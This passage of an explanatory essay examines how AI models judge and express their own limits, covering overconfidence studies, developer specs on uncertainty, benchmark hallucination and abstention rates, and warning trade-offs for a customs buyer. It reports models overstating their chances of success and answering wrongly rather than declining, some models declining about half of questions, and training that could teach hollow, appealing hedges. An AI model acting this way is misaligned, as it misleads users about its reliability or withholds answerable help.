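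GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many offers as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, mostly because it became more cautious in general. It got no better at predicting which tasks it could do. The models' decisions were reasonable given their stated estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

All the models Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their success on single programming tasks, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer models were not generally better at telling them apart, except within the Claude family. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study does not show how models released in late 2026 would do.

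More recently, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving way when a user objected, then measured how often they did. A model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. The most advanced models showed no detectably better self-knowledge. Training a model on records of its own behaviour taught it to make narrow predictions, but it also changed that behaviour, and the gains did not generalise far.

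These results fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that a model's internal probabilities help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models learned, to some extent, to recognise questions they could not answer. A model can have useful information about one answer and still have little to tell a buyer who asks what it is bad at. An importer who asks a customs system this may get a sensible account of AI assistants in general, which could easily leave out that system's trouble with returned goods.

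### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells models to "communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to do so more explicitly when an error could do serious harm (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. It also tells models to use ordinary phrases such as "I think", and to give percentages only if a user or developer asks for them.

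The document also warns against vagueness. In one example, a user asks why a company wants to buy another, and the model replies that it isn't really sure and it's all speculation. OpenAI counts this as a violation and prefers an answer that reports what is known and adds that neither company has confirmed it.

A vendor that builds a product on the model can override these default rules, even implicitly. A customs assistant instructed to be "brisk and reassuring" might express less doubt than the same model does in ChatGPT. The importer can ask the vendor for the instructions, or at least the ones about uncertainty.

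OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026. The notes also show pressure for fewer caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. Removing unnecessary caveats improves an answer, but users who can't check the answer are poorly placed to judge which caveats are unnecessary.

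When Anthropic announced the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, it said the document discusses "the high standards of honesty we want Claude to hold". But a model that honestly reports its estimate of its own ability can still mislead users about its limits if that estimate is too high, as it was in Barkan and colleagues' study.

Such documents describe intended behavior, so buyers also need measurements of actual behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the whole Model Spec. A score across so many topics is little help in judging whether a model expresses doubt when it should.

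### How often models decline and how often they are wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a more specific test, in which models answer difficult questions from business and academic fields without searching for the answers, and a wrong guess scores lower than an abstention. For three models from the first half of 2026, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on this test of 86% (GPT-5.5), 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 36% (Claude Opus 4.7).

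Each rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all the questions right, and its 86% rate applies to the other 43%. It therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows how much declining to answer can matter. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave responses that matched the facts about a subject equally often, but Gemma was wrong almost twice as often because it hardly ever declined. The table applies Kalai and colleagues' penalties to 100 questions, though the models might have answered fewer if their instructions had stated a penalty.

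| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57 | 37 | 6 | 57 | 20 | −54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KGHaluBench | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 38.8 | 8.8 | −51.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, KGHaluBench | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 | 38.8 | −19.9 | −137.2 |

The two small models tie on an ordinary benchmark but score almost 29 points apart with a penalty of 1. The tests use different questions, so their scores are not comparable.

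Models can also decline too often. On the same test, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. These figures come from questions meant to expose gaps in knowledge, and a customs product that can look up the current tariff should be wrong less often and need to decline less often. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### How forcefully to signal doubt

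Warren and colleagues' participants reacted only slightly to low-confidence indicators, which is one argument for models to state their limits more forcefully than they do now. Suppose readers move only halfway from certainty towards the figure they see. An answer marked "70% sure" would then leave them 85% sure, and the model would have to state 40% to leave them 70% sure.

But exaggerating doubt helps only if all readers discount it by about the same amount. A reader who takes the 40% literally will distrust a fairly good answer, and software that uses the figure to choose which answers to send to a broker will send too many. Readers who notice that "40%" answers are usually right may discount the next warning even more. Mild doubt can also work, as "I'm not sure, but..." did in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

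The main alternative is to train models to signal as much doubt as the evidence warrants, and no more. RLCR rewards this, and OpenAI's ranking also penalizes needless hedging. But readers may still ignore an accurate signal, and training does not yet make the signals accurate on every kind of task.

Developers could also let interfaces and buyers handle uncertain answers. The model would estimate how likely its answer is to be correct, and the product would use that estimate to show the answer, flag it or send it to a specialist. But a small firm may not know how to choose a threshold, and an interface can't recover information missing from the model's estimate.

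The importer's costs can be used to compare these positions. The selective warnings described earlier marked 170 of 1,000 answers and caught 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If a more cautious model marked 500 and caught 95, the extra 330 checks would cost $6,600, while correcting 80% of the 15 extra errors would save $4,800 at $400 each. If an error cost $10,000, the same checks would save $120,000. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the cost of an error, which the importer knows far better than the developer does.

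Developers should train the model to estimate its chance of being right as accurately as possible, and each buyer should decide how low that chance must fall before someone checks the answer. If a buyer sets no threshold, the product should use a default that is stricter where errors could be serious. Instructions to staff can still be forceful without misstating the odds.

Habituation is another argument against making warnings more forceful in general. In the example, 47% of the selective warnings mark a real error, but only 19% of the cautious model's do. A clerk who finds nothing wrong after four out of five warnings may stop checking. This is a guess, because the experiments on doubt did not follow people over months. Accurate signals reduce the risk but don't remove it, because if a system is right 99% of the time, even well-aimed warnings would be rare, and many could still be false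 alarms.

Competition also discourages developers from training models to express more doubt. Raters, voters and buyers may prefer a more confident rival, much as Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the objective persona. Signalling doubt accurately should lose fewer customers than signalling it forcefully, because the model can still answer plainly when it is likely to be right. Refusals can also be more useful if they tell users where to find reliable information, as *KGHaluBench* recommends. Buyers can change the incentive by penalising wrong answers when they score rival systems, since a vendor that loses a sale over its error rate has a reason to reduce it.

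Statements about whole kinds of task can also go out of date as models rapidly improve. A model learns much of what it can say about AI from documents older than itself, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that its description of itself is largely generic. If it warns users that language models are poor at arithmetic, the warning may describe systems from years ago. Developers' rules go out of date too, and OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering.

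A forceful warning does more damage when it is out of date. If an update raised the customs system's accuracy on unusual shipments from 70% to 97%, the $20 checks would no longer be worthwhile, but the importer would keep paying for them if the notice still read "send this to the broker". Statements about kinds of task should therefore be based on recent tests, not on the model's general description of itself, and should include the date and model version. The buyer or vendor is better placed than the model to provide these statements.

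Finally, expressing uncertainty could lead people to trust a system more than they should. A clerk might reason that a system that sometimes expresses uncertainty must be reliable when it doesn't. No study seems to have tested this directly, and the experiments on first-person doubt and on refusals showed no sign of it.

The risk may grow if developers discover that buyers like humility. A model can produce modest phrases as easily as headings and tables, and training on people's preferences could teach it to add "I may be wrong" wherever readers like it. If the phrase appears as often in right answers as in wrong ones, it makes answers more appealing without helping buyers judge which ones are correct.
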